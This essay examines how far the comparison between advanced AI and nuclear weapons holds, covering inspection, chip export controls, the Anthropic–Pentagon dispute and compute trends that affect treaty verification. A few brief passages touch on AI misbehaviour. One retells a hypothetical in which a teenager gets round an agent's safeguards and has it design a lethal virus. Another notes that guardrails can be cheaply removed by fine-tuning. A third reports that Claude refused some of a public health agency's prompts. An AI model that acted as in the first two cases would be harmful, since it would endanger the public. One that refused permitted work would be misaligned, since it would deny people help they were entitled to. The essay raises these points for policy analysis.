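# How AI differs from nuclear weapons: the main objections to the comparison

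## What the comparison with nuclear weapons claims

Scientists, company executives and governments often compare advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to nuclear weapons. They use the comparison to convey how dangerous AI could become, to justify a race to build it first, and to propose ways of controlling it. Writers have also likened AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, but the nuclear comparison appears to have prevailed, according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026). In September 2026 the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, told the UN Security Council that states must now regulate AI "just as with the atom back then" (*Tech leaders to UN*, AsiaOne, 2026).

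Critics reply that the two technologies are too different to compare. AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies build it, it needs no material like enriched uranium, and models spread by copying. Most of these differences are real. How much they matter depends on which claim the comparison is meant to support, and people have used it to support at least four.

### Nuclear weapons and how states control them

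A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, fissile materials that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium is less than one per cent uranium-235, the form that splits readily. Enrichment raises that share to a few per cent for most power reactors and around 90 per cent for bombs. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant can separate it from the used fuel.

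The United States built the first nuclear bombs through the Manhattan Project, a secret Second World War programme in which the government worked with private firms. It tested one in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in an explosion code-named Trinity, and dropped another on Hiroshima on 6 August.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, rests on a bargain. The five states that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 could keep their arsenals but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The other members agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, check that they complied. In return, they gained access to civilian nuclear technology.

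The agency calls these checks safeguards. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count it, compare the count with the records and look for signs of undeclared work. Afina and Lewis (2023) explain in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that plutonium and enriched uranium leave measurable signatures, so inspectors can uncover a secret programme from even tiny traces.

### What the AI terms mean

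A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run a copy. Some developers release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and modify. Others keep the file private and sell access to the model, but a rival can still train its own model on the stronger model's outputs, a technique called distillation. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were widely used across the American economy, and concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

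Compute means the chips and processing time that developers use to train and run models, often measured in operations. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that would far surpass them at nearly all of it.

Economists call a technology general-purpose when most of the economy uses it, it keeps improving, and it prompts further inventions. Electricity is the usual example. Dual-use is a looser term for anything with civilian uses and military or otherwise harmful ones. AI is both general-purpose and dual-use, while uranium enrichment is only dual-use. An excludable input is something a producer needs but others can withhold. Enriched uranium is excludable, but people disagree about whether AI chips are, and this is one of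 the main points in dispute.

### Four arguments that share one comparison

In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI as a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The signatories compared priorities, not death tolls, and took no position on who should build AI or how anyone might control it. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from CISAC, a Stanford security centre, objects even to this limited comparison. It warns that equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race. The nonprofit's director, Dan Hendrycks, later compared the dangers more directly. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), he, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur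 Alexandr Wang wrote that superintelligence would be "the most precarious technological development since the nuclear bomb".

Others use the comparison to call for a crash programme. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan advisory body, delivered its *2024 Annual Report to Congress* (2024) on 19 November 2024. Its top recommendation was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, MeriTalk reported. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, argued to the press that countries which exploit rapid technological change first can often shift the global balance of power, though Reuters noted that the commission offered no specific investment strategy. A year later the White House (2025) invoked the Manhattan Project's "urgency and ambition" when it launched the Genesis Mission. That programme aims to speed up scientific discovery with AI, which is a different goal from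 beating a rival to AGI, so the phrase "Manhattan Project" alone is weak evidence of what a government intends.

The best-known proposal for inspection is OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published on 22 May. They wrote that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA", an international authority with the power to inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment. It would oversee any project above a certain level of capability or compute, and smaller projects would be exempt. Altman repeated the call in New Delhi in February 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, instead wants something closer to the American aviation regulator, with the power to block a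 release, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*. President Trump told the UN in September 2026 that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose denying advanced AI chips to terrorists and small pariah states. They want governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Sellers would need a licence naming each chip's recipient, officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and chips could shut down if someone moved them to a forbidden country. Others would deny chips to a great power as well. Amodei, for example, likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

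Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject another. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the danger is real and want to control the chips, but they oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence. They argue that China would not stand by while the United States pursued one, and that the likely result would be sabotage and escalation. They also base this conclusion on nuclear history, but on the Cold War standoff rather than the wartime race to build the bomb.

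### When a difference matters

The four arguments have a common form:

1. The nuclear case had a certain feature.
2. That feature explains some outcome.
3. AI has the same feature.
4. So AI will bring, or allow, the same outcome.

Proponents rarely write the steps out. Spelled out, their arguments rely on quite different features.

| Conclusion about AI | Feature of the nuclear case | Outcome it would explain |
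|---|---|---|
| AI is as dangerous as the bomb | The technology could destroy societies | Governments treated its control as urgent |
| A state should run a crash programme | The first to succeed gained a decisive weapon, and a state could get there by concentrating money and talent | The United States had the bomb before its rivals |
| An international body could inspect AI | Bombs need a material that inspectors can count and trace | The IAEA can detect diversion to weapons |
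| States can deny key inputs to rivals | The material is hard to make and few can supply it | Most countries never built a bomb |

A difference between AI and nuclear weapons weakens an argument based on the comparison only if the argument relies on the feature that differs. For example, the objection that AI has no countable material weakens the case for inspection but doesn't defeat it. Weighing a country's plutonium helps an inspector estimate how many bombs it could make, but an inspector who finds one file of model weights can't infer how many copies exist elsewhere. An IAEA for AI would therefore have to measure something else, and OpenAI suggested tracking compute and energy use when it first proposed such an authority.

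The same objection does not weaken the claim that AI is dangerous. A lethal virus is still dangerous even though a laboratory can grow it from a tiny sample. If anything, the difference adds to the danger. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that outsiders can fairly easily notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing borders, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading once its developer has openly released it. Users can also cheaply remove the model's guardrails with further training.

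Afina and Lewis do dispute the danger, but on separate grounds. They wrote in June 2023 that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had proved what nuclear weapons could do, while no hard scientific evidence yet showed that AI posed a catastrophic risk. Only evidence about AI can settle that point. Their objection also applies indirectly to the case for inspection, because they name the fear of nuclear war as a main reason states founded the IAEA.

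A critic can also attack the second step without discussing AI, by arguing that countable material doesn't explain, or only partly explains, why nuclear control worked. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports such an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues, who hold that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both stood to gain from stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. If they are right, an AI treaty would lack the shared interest that made the NPT possible, even with a perfect method of counting chips.

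### What researchers use the comparison for

Sophia Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English, and followed up the reference lists. A work had to focus on the risks or governance of AI and draw explicitly on the nuclear domain, in which she includes Cold War strategy. She excluded works that engaged too little with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations, or only proposed applying existing law to particular military uses of AI. These rules made her sample less likely to include writers who examined the nuclear record and found no lessons for AI.

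The works fall into four problem areas. Some examine how societies first tried to control a transformative technology. Toby Ord, for example, describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and infers that a leading AI project could not rely on secrecy to gain time for safety research. Writers in the second area, international security, mostly decline to call competition over AI an arms race, because AI is not a specific weapon, but they often use theories of deterrence. The third area is international institutions and agreements, where the IAEA is often proposed as a model and often criticised as one. The fourth is domestic safety regulation, which draws largely on lessons from nuclear power and other hazardous industries, such as requiring a developer to show in advance that its risks stay below a set threshold. Work in this last area hardly compares AI with a weapon, so many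 of the standard objections do not apply to it.

Hatz finds that the same differences come up repeatedly. AI is software, is hard to monitor, and advances faster than nuclear technology did. Private industry leads its development, whereas states took control of nuclear technology early. There is also no global agreement about AI's risks like the agreement about nuclear risks after Hiroshima.

Her central finding is that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear weapons are not closely alike. First, nuclear strategy provides concepts. Hendrycks and colleagues start from mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return, and derive "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. Second, nuclear history provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the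 Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A treaty that locked in one country's lead in AI would probably look no fairer to the others. Third, the early plans for nuclear control widen the range of proposals that people will discuss. Governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear work to an international body, so an international monopoly over compute is at least thinkable.

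This is a good answer to anyone who calls the comparison useless, but the better critics make a narrower claim. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get without them. They argue that AI has no such input. This is an objection to copying a policy, and Hatz largely accepts it. She counts learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI as one of the benefits of making the comparison. But if every successful criticism counts in the comparison's favour, it is hard to see what could count against it. Her finding narrows the critics' target to the direct transfer of policies and institutions. The arguments for inspection or denial depend on such a transfer, so her finding does not defend them against this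 criticism.

Borrowing a concept from nuclear strategy can also mean making a prediction about AI. Calling a standoff "deterrence" claims little by itself, but Hendrycks and colleagues also predict that mutual sabotage will restrain AI projects by default, because such projects are relatively easy to disrupt. This prediction requires the two situations to be alike in practice. It fails if data centres are harder to cripple than they expect, or if rivals cannot tell in time which project threatens them.

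A precedent can widen the debate by showing that politicians once took a bold idea seriously, but it can't show that the idea would work. It lends respectability to bold ideas of every kind, including both the crash programme and international control. Horowitz and Kahn also object that working on an "IAEA for AI" takes effort away from existing standards bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which they consider better models for governing AI.

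## A general-purpose technology built by private companies

The simplest objection to the comparison is that AI is not a weapon. Horowitz and Kahn listed this first among three differences in June 2025, ahead of the lack of an excludable input and the gradual way in which AI gains strategic value. They grant that splitting the atom isn't inherently a weapon either. But the bomb is by far its most important use in world politics, nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and fears about bombs influence debates about reactors. By contrast, they expect most uses of AI to be commercial, and many of the military ones, such as software that helps officers weigh decisions, are not weapons.

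If AI is a general-purpose technology, denying it to other countries harms them far more than denying them plutonium. A country without bomb-grade uranium loses little except the bomb, but one without advanced AI also loses a tool for its hospitals, banks and factories, which gives it a strong reason to find a substitute.

AI's generality does much less to weaken the claim that AI is dangerous. Horowitz and Kahn call it uncertain whether models help unskilled people to make weapons of mass destruction. They argue that even if models do, AI would be one aid among several, like a larger supply of physics PhDs, "and we don't regulate advanced degrees like we do weapons". This comparison is weak because a doctorate takes years and trains one person, while a developer can give millions of people access to a model within days. Governments also restrict some degrees. Britain requires many foreign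 postgraduates to get security clearance before they study subjects that could help a weapons programme.

In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, published on his blog Noahpinion in early March 2026, the economist Noah Smith argues that AI is turning into a weapon. A chatbot could only explain how to do harm, he writes, whereas AI agents can increasingly carry out the steps. He imagines an angry teenager who gets round an agent's safeguards, tells it to design a lethal virus with a long incubation period, and has it find a laboratory that will post him a sample. Smith asks why anyone may use such an agent when Americans may own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun. One good answer he considers is that people can also commit mass murder with cars, which states allow because the economy needs them. He suspects the real reason is that nobody has yet used an agent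 for a massacre.

His scenario needs several things to go wrong, including a laboratory that fills the order without checking it. But his own example of the car weakens the "not a weapon" objection more than he notices, because it shows that a government can control who uses a dangerous technology, and how, without classing it as a weapon. States license drivers, register vehicles and set safety standards for cars, which no state classes as weapons.

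### Where civil use ends and military use begins

Nuclear technology is also dual-use, so having peaceful uses does not by itself set AI apart. Klyman and Piliero (2024) argue in *AI and the A-bomb* that hard lines separate peaceful nuclear work from military work. A country can run a reactor without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium from the used fuel, two processes that they say have no peaceful purpose. No such line separates harmless AI from harmful AI. The same system that helps a chemist find a drug could help a terrorist make a neurotoxin, and one that writes a company's mass emails could also write disinformation.

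Civilian and military nuclear technology are less separate than this objection implies. France separates plutonium from used fuel on a commercial scale and reuses it in power reactors. Some civilian research reactors have run on bomb-grade uranium. Power stations and bombs also use uranium enriched by the same process, and a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done well over half the work of enriching it for a bomb. Natural uranium contains about one atom of uranium-235 in every 140. To reach 4 per cent, a plant removes about 115 of the other atoms, which leaves one in 25. Removing nearly all of the remaining 24 gives bomb-grade material.

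States have moved from civil nuclear programmes to military ones. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A civil programme differs from a military one by degree, in how far the state enriches uranium, how much material it keeps, and whether it lets inspectors in.

A weaker version of Klyman and Piliero's conclusion still holds. Although physics sets no sharp boundary for nuclear technology, instruments can measure physical quantities, so states can agree on a limit and check compliance. Nobody has a comparable way to measure a model's purpose.

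Records from a lawsuit between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, show how developers restrict the use of their models instead. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three layers of protection for the commercial version of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic trains it to behave reliably, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful activity, and makes users accept a policy on permitted uses. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency, used the commercial version in 2025, Claude refused some of its prompts. National security agencies get dedicated models called Claude Gov, under a policy that allows offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. That policy still forbade mass surveillance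 of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see what the department typed and had no technical means of enforcing the ban, which existed only in a contract.

The NPT's bargain makes sense because a state can have nuclear electricity without the weapon. With AI, the same model provides the benefit and the danger, so the bargain can't be copied directly. The best available substitute is for the developer to sell access to the model and keep the weights, much as a supplier can provide a country with reactor fuel without providing an enrichment plant. The developer can then refuse certain requests and cut off a customer. This works only while the developer keeps control of the model, and it lets a private company decide who may use the model and for what.

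### Who owned the bomb, and who owns the models

Private companies also helped to build the bomb. DuPont charged its costs plus a one-dollar fee to build and run the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made the plutonium. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman ran uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. But the US Army commissioned and paid for the work, and was the only customer. Congress then turned this arrangement into a legal monopoly. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian commission ownership of fissile material and of the plants that produced it in quantity, banned patents on nuclear weapons, and made information about them secret by default. No American company could own a power reactor until Congress changed the law in 1954.

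Private companies have led the development of AI, whereas governments led that of nuclear weapons. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, observes that the main actors, investment and intellectual property are all in the private sector, and that governments have missed their chance to monopolise the technology. Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. These figures are old and don't show who paid for the models. Still, the American military was buying its most capable models from companies in 2025. That July it gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to bring AI into its work. DuPont had one customer for its plutonium and no say in finding others, but AI companies need many customers. As Horowitz and Kahn point out, this gives them a reason to spread their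 models widely.

Private ownership mainly weakens the case for a crash programme. The Manhattan Project brought together money and talent that nobody else would have combined for that purpose. Several AI companies have already combined both, so a government that wanted its own project would have to hire these companies, compete with them or take them over. It could do any of these, as the Army did when it hired DuPont to work on the bomb, but the Manhattan Project is not evidence that AI needs the state to step in for it to exist.

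This difference has little effect on inspection. Companies may dislike having their models inspected, but treaties have dealt with private owners before. Private utilities own nuclear reactors in Japan, and the IAEA inspects them. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit commercial chemical plants. Klyman and Piliero themselves recommend following the Outer Space Treaty, which holds each state responsible for what its companies do in space.

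### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the question of who controls privately built AI reached the courts. The previous autumn, the Department of War had told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen.

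On 24 February the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that the department had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it did not, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was thus threatening to treat the company as either a danger or indispensable.

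Anthropic refused. On the 27th President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, though some had up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even non-military business. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department the same day. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next morning a senior official at the department, who was still negotiating, emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

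Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the measures were illegal. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under the law it relied on. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin noted that the department could still choose another supplier. The government planned to appeal, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*.

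Anthropic won the first case but has, for now, lost the second. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, with one of its three judges dissenting. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned that weighing the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree, because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

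Defending the government for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but it does not explain why a contractor that makes office furniture for the army should also have to stop using Claude.

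### Would any state allow it?

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, took the nuclear comparison as his starting point when he wrote about the dispute. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, published within days of the break, he held Amodei to his remark about chips for China and nuclear weapons for North Korea. His argument has three steps:

1. Nuclear weapons limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, which has none, but not North Korea, which has some.
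2. If AI becomes as powerful, a company that decides how its models are used holds power that could rival the American military's.
3. No state will tolerate an independent power of that kind on its territory.

Thompson concludes that Anthropic must either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. He says he doesn't want the company destroyed. His claim is about what states do. He also thinks elected officials should make these decisions, but he argues that separately.

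Thompson's argument depends on the condition in its second step, that AI becomes powerful enough to rival the military. He says himself that current models obviously do not. The argument is awkward for Amodei, who predicts that AI will become that powerful, but not for someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary commercial technology. By November 2026 neither of Thompson's outcomes had come about. Anthropic was still in court and still in business, and federal agencies had spent the spring discussing how to use its new model, Mythos, for cybersecurity. These events do not refute Thompson, because a defender can say that AI was not yet powerful enough to force the choice.

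The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case, replied in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*. He accepts that the department could refuse to buy Claude on Anthropic's terms, and says that in Hegseth's place he would probably have refused too, because an army can't let a supplier have the power to turn off its equipment. He objects to punishing the company for saying no, and gives two reasons why the nuclear comparison can't justify it.

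First, a bomb does one thing, while AI resembles industrialisation, which transformed the whole economy. Industrialisation also produced terrible weapons, including poison gas, aerial bombing and eventually the nuclear bomb. Free societies restricted those weapons without giving the state the right to seize any factory or ruin any manufacturer that turned it down. Patel wants the same approach for AI, with bans on particular destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and laws against government abuses, such as mass surveillance.

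The historical record is mixed. Democracies took sweeping control of private factories during both world wars, and the Defense Production Act, which Hegseth threatened to use, dates from the Korean War. But a court ruling from the same war supports Patel's view of peacetime law and property. When President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress.

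A bigger difficulty is that societies restricted more than the *use* of industrial weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention also bans making and holding chemical weapons, and requires states to declare the chemicals that go into them. A law against releasing a virus would not deter Smith's teenager, who wants to bring down civilisation and doesn't mind going to prison. If industrialisation is the right comparison, it supports more control over dangerous ingredients than Patel proposes.

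Patel's other reason is that the government could buy AI from half a dozen competitors, so it could hardly claim that it had to override one company's property rights. The facts of the dispute support him, since Hegseth boasted of his other vendors and one of them signed on the day of the deadline.

But this argument is also conditional. Patel agrees that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and its lead might let it take over the world, it should not be a private company. He expects many competitors at every level of the industry. He therefore agrees with Thompson about a monopolist with overwhelming power, but they disagree about whether one will appear.

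Smith doubts that competition would help. If a handful of executives each controlled a superintelligence, he writes, they would rule as a set of warlords and governments would be subordinate to all of them. He assumes that the companies would effectively control force as well as models, and that governments, which already have armies, police and courts, would not intervene. Patel assumes the opposite, that AI amplifies whatever power people already have, which favours the state. On that view, competition makes government surveillance harder to prevent, because once many suppliers exist, at least one will sell the government what Anthropic refused to sell. A company's refusal therefore cannot protect citizens for long, so the protection has to come from law.

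Patel also does not think that handing AI to the state would make it safer. He quotes Anthropic's suggestion that the most advanced systems may need oversight closer to that of nuclear energy or finance, and worries that officials would abuse it. A government could call a model manipulative for criticising its tariffs, or a threat to national security for refusing to help with surveillance. Vague powers do carry that risk, but civilian nuclear regulation mostly concerns the safe running of licensed plants, which is a much narrower power than the right to seize an industry. His worry is therefore a stronger argument against badly drafted rules than against licensing itself.

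### One person's decision

Gibbons criticises much of the nuclear comparison but finds it useful for one aspect of private control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, from anywhere in the world. The head of a leading AI company can also affect millions of people by deciding to release a model. A launch can kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while the harm from a released model comes later, when other people misuse it.

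An executive's power over AI looks smaller than a president's power over nuclear weapons in two ways. A company can withdraw a model that it has kept on its own servers, whereas nobody can recall a launched missile. An executive who holds a model back also can't stop a rival from releasing a similar one. However, voters can remove a president but not the head of a company.

Gibbons notes that many people already think the nuclear arrangement gives one person too much power. Members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons first, most Americans say in polls that they are uncomfortable with the arrangement, and some other nuclear states require more than one person to agree. This complicates Thompson's preference for leaving decisions about AI to the president and Congress, because Congress has no vote on an order to launch nuclear weapons.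 A government that took over AI on that model would move the decision from a few executives to one president.

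## No scarce material, and models that can be copied

The second difference Horowitz and Kahn list is about control. An export cartel, as they call the non-proliferation regime, can deny a country a material only if the country can't make it, buy it from a supplier that breaks the cartel's rules, or do without it. Plutonium and enriched uranium have mostly met these conditions, but Horowitz and Kahn think compute, the nearest counterpart in AI, does not.

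### What makes uranium and chips hard to get

Uranium is roughly as common in the Earth's crust as tin, and countries on several continents mine it. So it is misleading for Horowitz and Kahn to put part of the difference down to geography, on the grounds that nuclear technology needs raw materials that only a few places have. The hard part is building a plant to enrich uranium, which perhaps a dozen countries can do. Advanced chips are also scarce because they are hard to make. Silicon comes from sand, but one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the best chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Nvidia, an American company, dominates chip design. At its narrowest point, this supply chain is more concentrated than uranium enrichment.

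Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) build on this in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that governments can detect, withhold and measure compute, and that few companies supply it. But they recommend exempting small-scale computing, because controls that reached everyone's computers would threaten privacy and concentrate power. The parallel with uranium therefore holds best for the largest AI projects.

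| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of supply | About a dozen countries can enrich uranium | One company makes most advanced chips, with machines from one other |
| Ease of detection | Tiny traces can reveal secret work | Size and power use reveal large data centres, but small clusters can hide |
| Amount needed for the same result | Nearly constant | Falls every year as algorithms improve |
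| Copying the finished product | Impossible, since each bomb needs its own material | Easy, though each running copy needs chips |

Both AI chips and nuclear technology have been smuggled, so smuggling separates the two cases less clearly than critics suggest. Horowitz and Kahn point to reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. A smuggled chip is ready to use, though, while a country with stolen centrifuge designs still has to build a plant and run it for years.

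Mauricio Baker (2023) gives the main reply on inspection in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*. He reviewed how inspectors checked three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that states could make AI treaties about as manageable to verify, if they prepared. They would need to develop ways to check what a chip had been doing without exposing its owner's secrets, and to start a partial inspection system early. His conclusion depends on the assumption that AI development uses thousands of specialised chips.

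### Amodei and Huang on selling chips to China

In January 2026 the US government was moving to let Nvidia sell China its H200, an older but still powerful chip. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reported that Amodei called the plan "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) reported that he also said the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips. His argument depends on that claim, because refusing to sell China chips it could easily make would achieve little.

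Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied hard for the sales, which the government approved in return for a 25 per cent fee, according to NDTV's *Jensen Huang Slams Dario Amodei's 'Nukes To North Korea' AI Chip Analogy*. At Stanford he called the comparison with atomic bombs "stupid". He said that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips and that he recommends them to his own family, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. That is a fair answer to Amodei's wording, since a chip is not a finished weapon, but it doesn't address the comparison between chips and a weapon's ingredients.

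In the interview *Jensen Huang*, Patel suggested to Huang that compute is like enriched uranium because both have good and bad uses. Huang called this a "lousy analogy" and replied, "It's a chip, and it's a chip that they can make themselves." He argued that China has plenty of energy, so it can make up for slower chips by connecting more of them. Patel cited estimates that China could produce only about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, and said that the heads of Chinese AI companies complain of a shortage. Huang conceded that Chinese companies buy from Nvidia because its chips are better.

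Both men have money at stake. Huang wants to sell the chips, and says that Nvidia has lost most of its once large share of the Chinese market. Amodei's company, Anthropic, competes with Chinese developers, who would be weaker with fewer chips. But he was also criticising a business partner, since Nvidia and Microsoft had announced plans to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, as eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) noted.

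Their disagreement is partly about time. If China can eventually make enough chips but can't yet, export controls delay China. Horowitz and Kahn accept that controls can cause this delay, and say the question is then how to use the time.

The uranium comparison also supports less than Patel supposed. Suppliers routinely sell enriched uranium to other countries as reactor fuel, under safeguards, although he said that nobody wants to send it abroad. Treating chips like uranium could therefore mean selling them under licence, or selling only the weaker ones. The second policy works less well for chips than for uranium, because on Huang's own account enough old chips can do the work of new ones, whereas no quantity of reactor fuel will explode like a bomb unless someone enriches it further.

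### How quickly the amount needed falls

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and the US government has since disclosed that 4 kilograms can be enough for a bomb. Decades of weapons research cut the requirement by about a third, and the physics of the chain reaction prevents it from falling much further.

AI has improved far faster. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, and then related capability to training compute:

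capability = *k* × ln(compute) + *b*

Here *k* measures how much extra compute helps, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. To estimate *k*, they used three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family share a training method. Their average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by about 0.297 a year. A developer can therefore reach the same capability a year later with about one-sixth of the compute, because ln(compute) can fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77.

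The table below applies this to a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. Training it would take about 32,000 chips running for 90 days if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a realistic rate for Nvidia's H100 chip from 2022.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations after one year | Operations after three years | Chips after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 |
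| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 4.6 × 10²³ | 150 |
| 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 × 10²³ | 44 |

An inspector could hardly miss 32,000 chips in one place, but 150 would fit in a single room. The lowest rate in the table is an earlier estimate. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines it with the trend that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing each year. If efficiency also grows sixfold each year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $210,000 in three years. The paper concludes that monitoring must either cover a large share of the world's chips from the start or keep expanding.

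The sixfold figure is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no gain to fiftyfold, which is wide mainly because the LLaMA families imply very different values of *k*. The highest rate in the table comes from the same study, but it tracks the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones. The method also assumes that better algorithms help small and large training runs equally, which Ho and colleagues could not test with their data. Even a threefold gain would leave a fixed compute limit badly out of date within a few years.

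In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders had assumed far more. Within a day backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more, and that what matters is how much compute the dangerous capabilities need.

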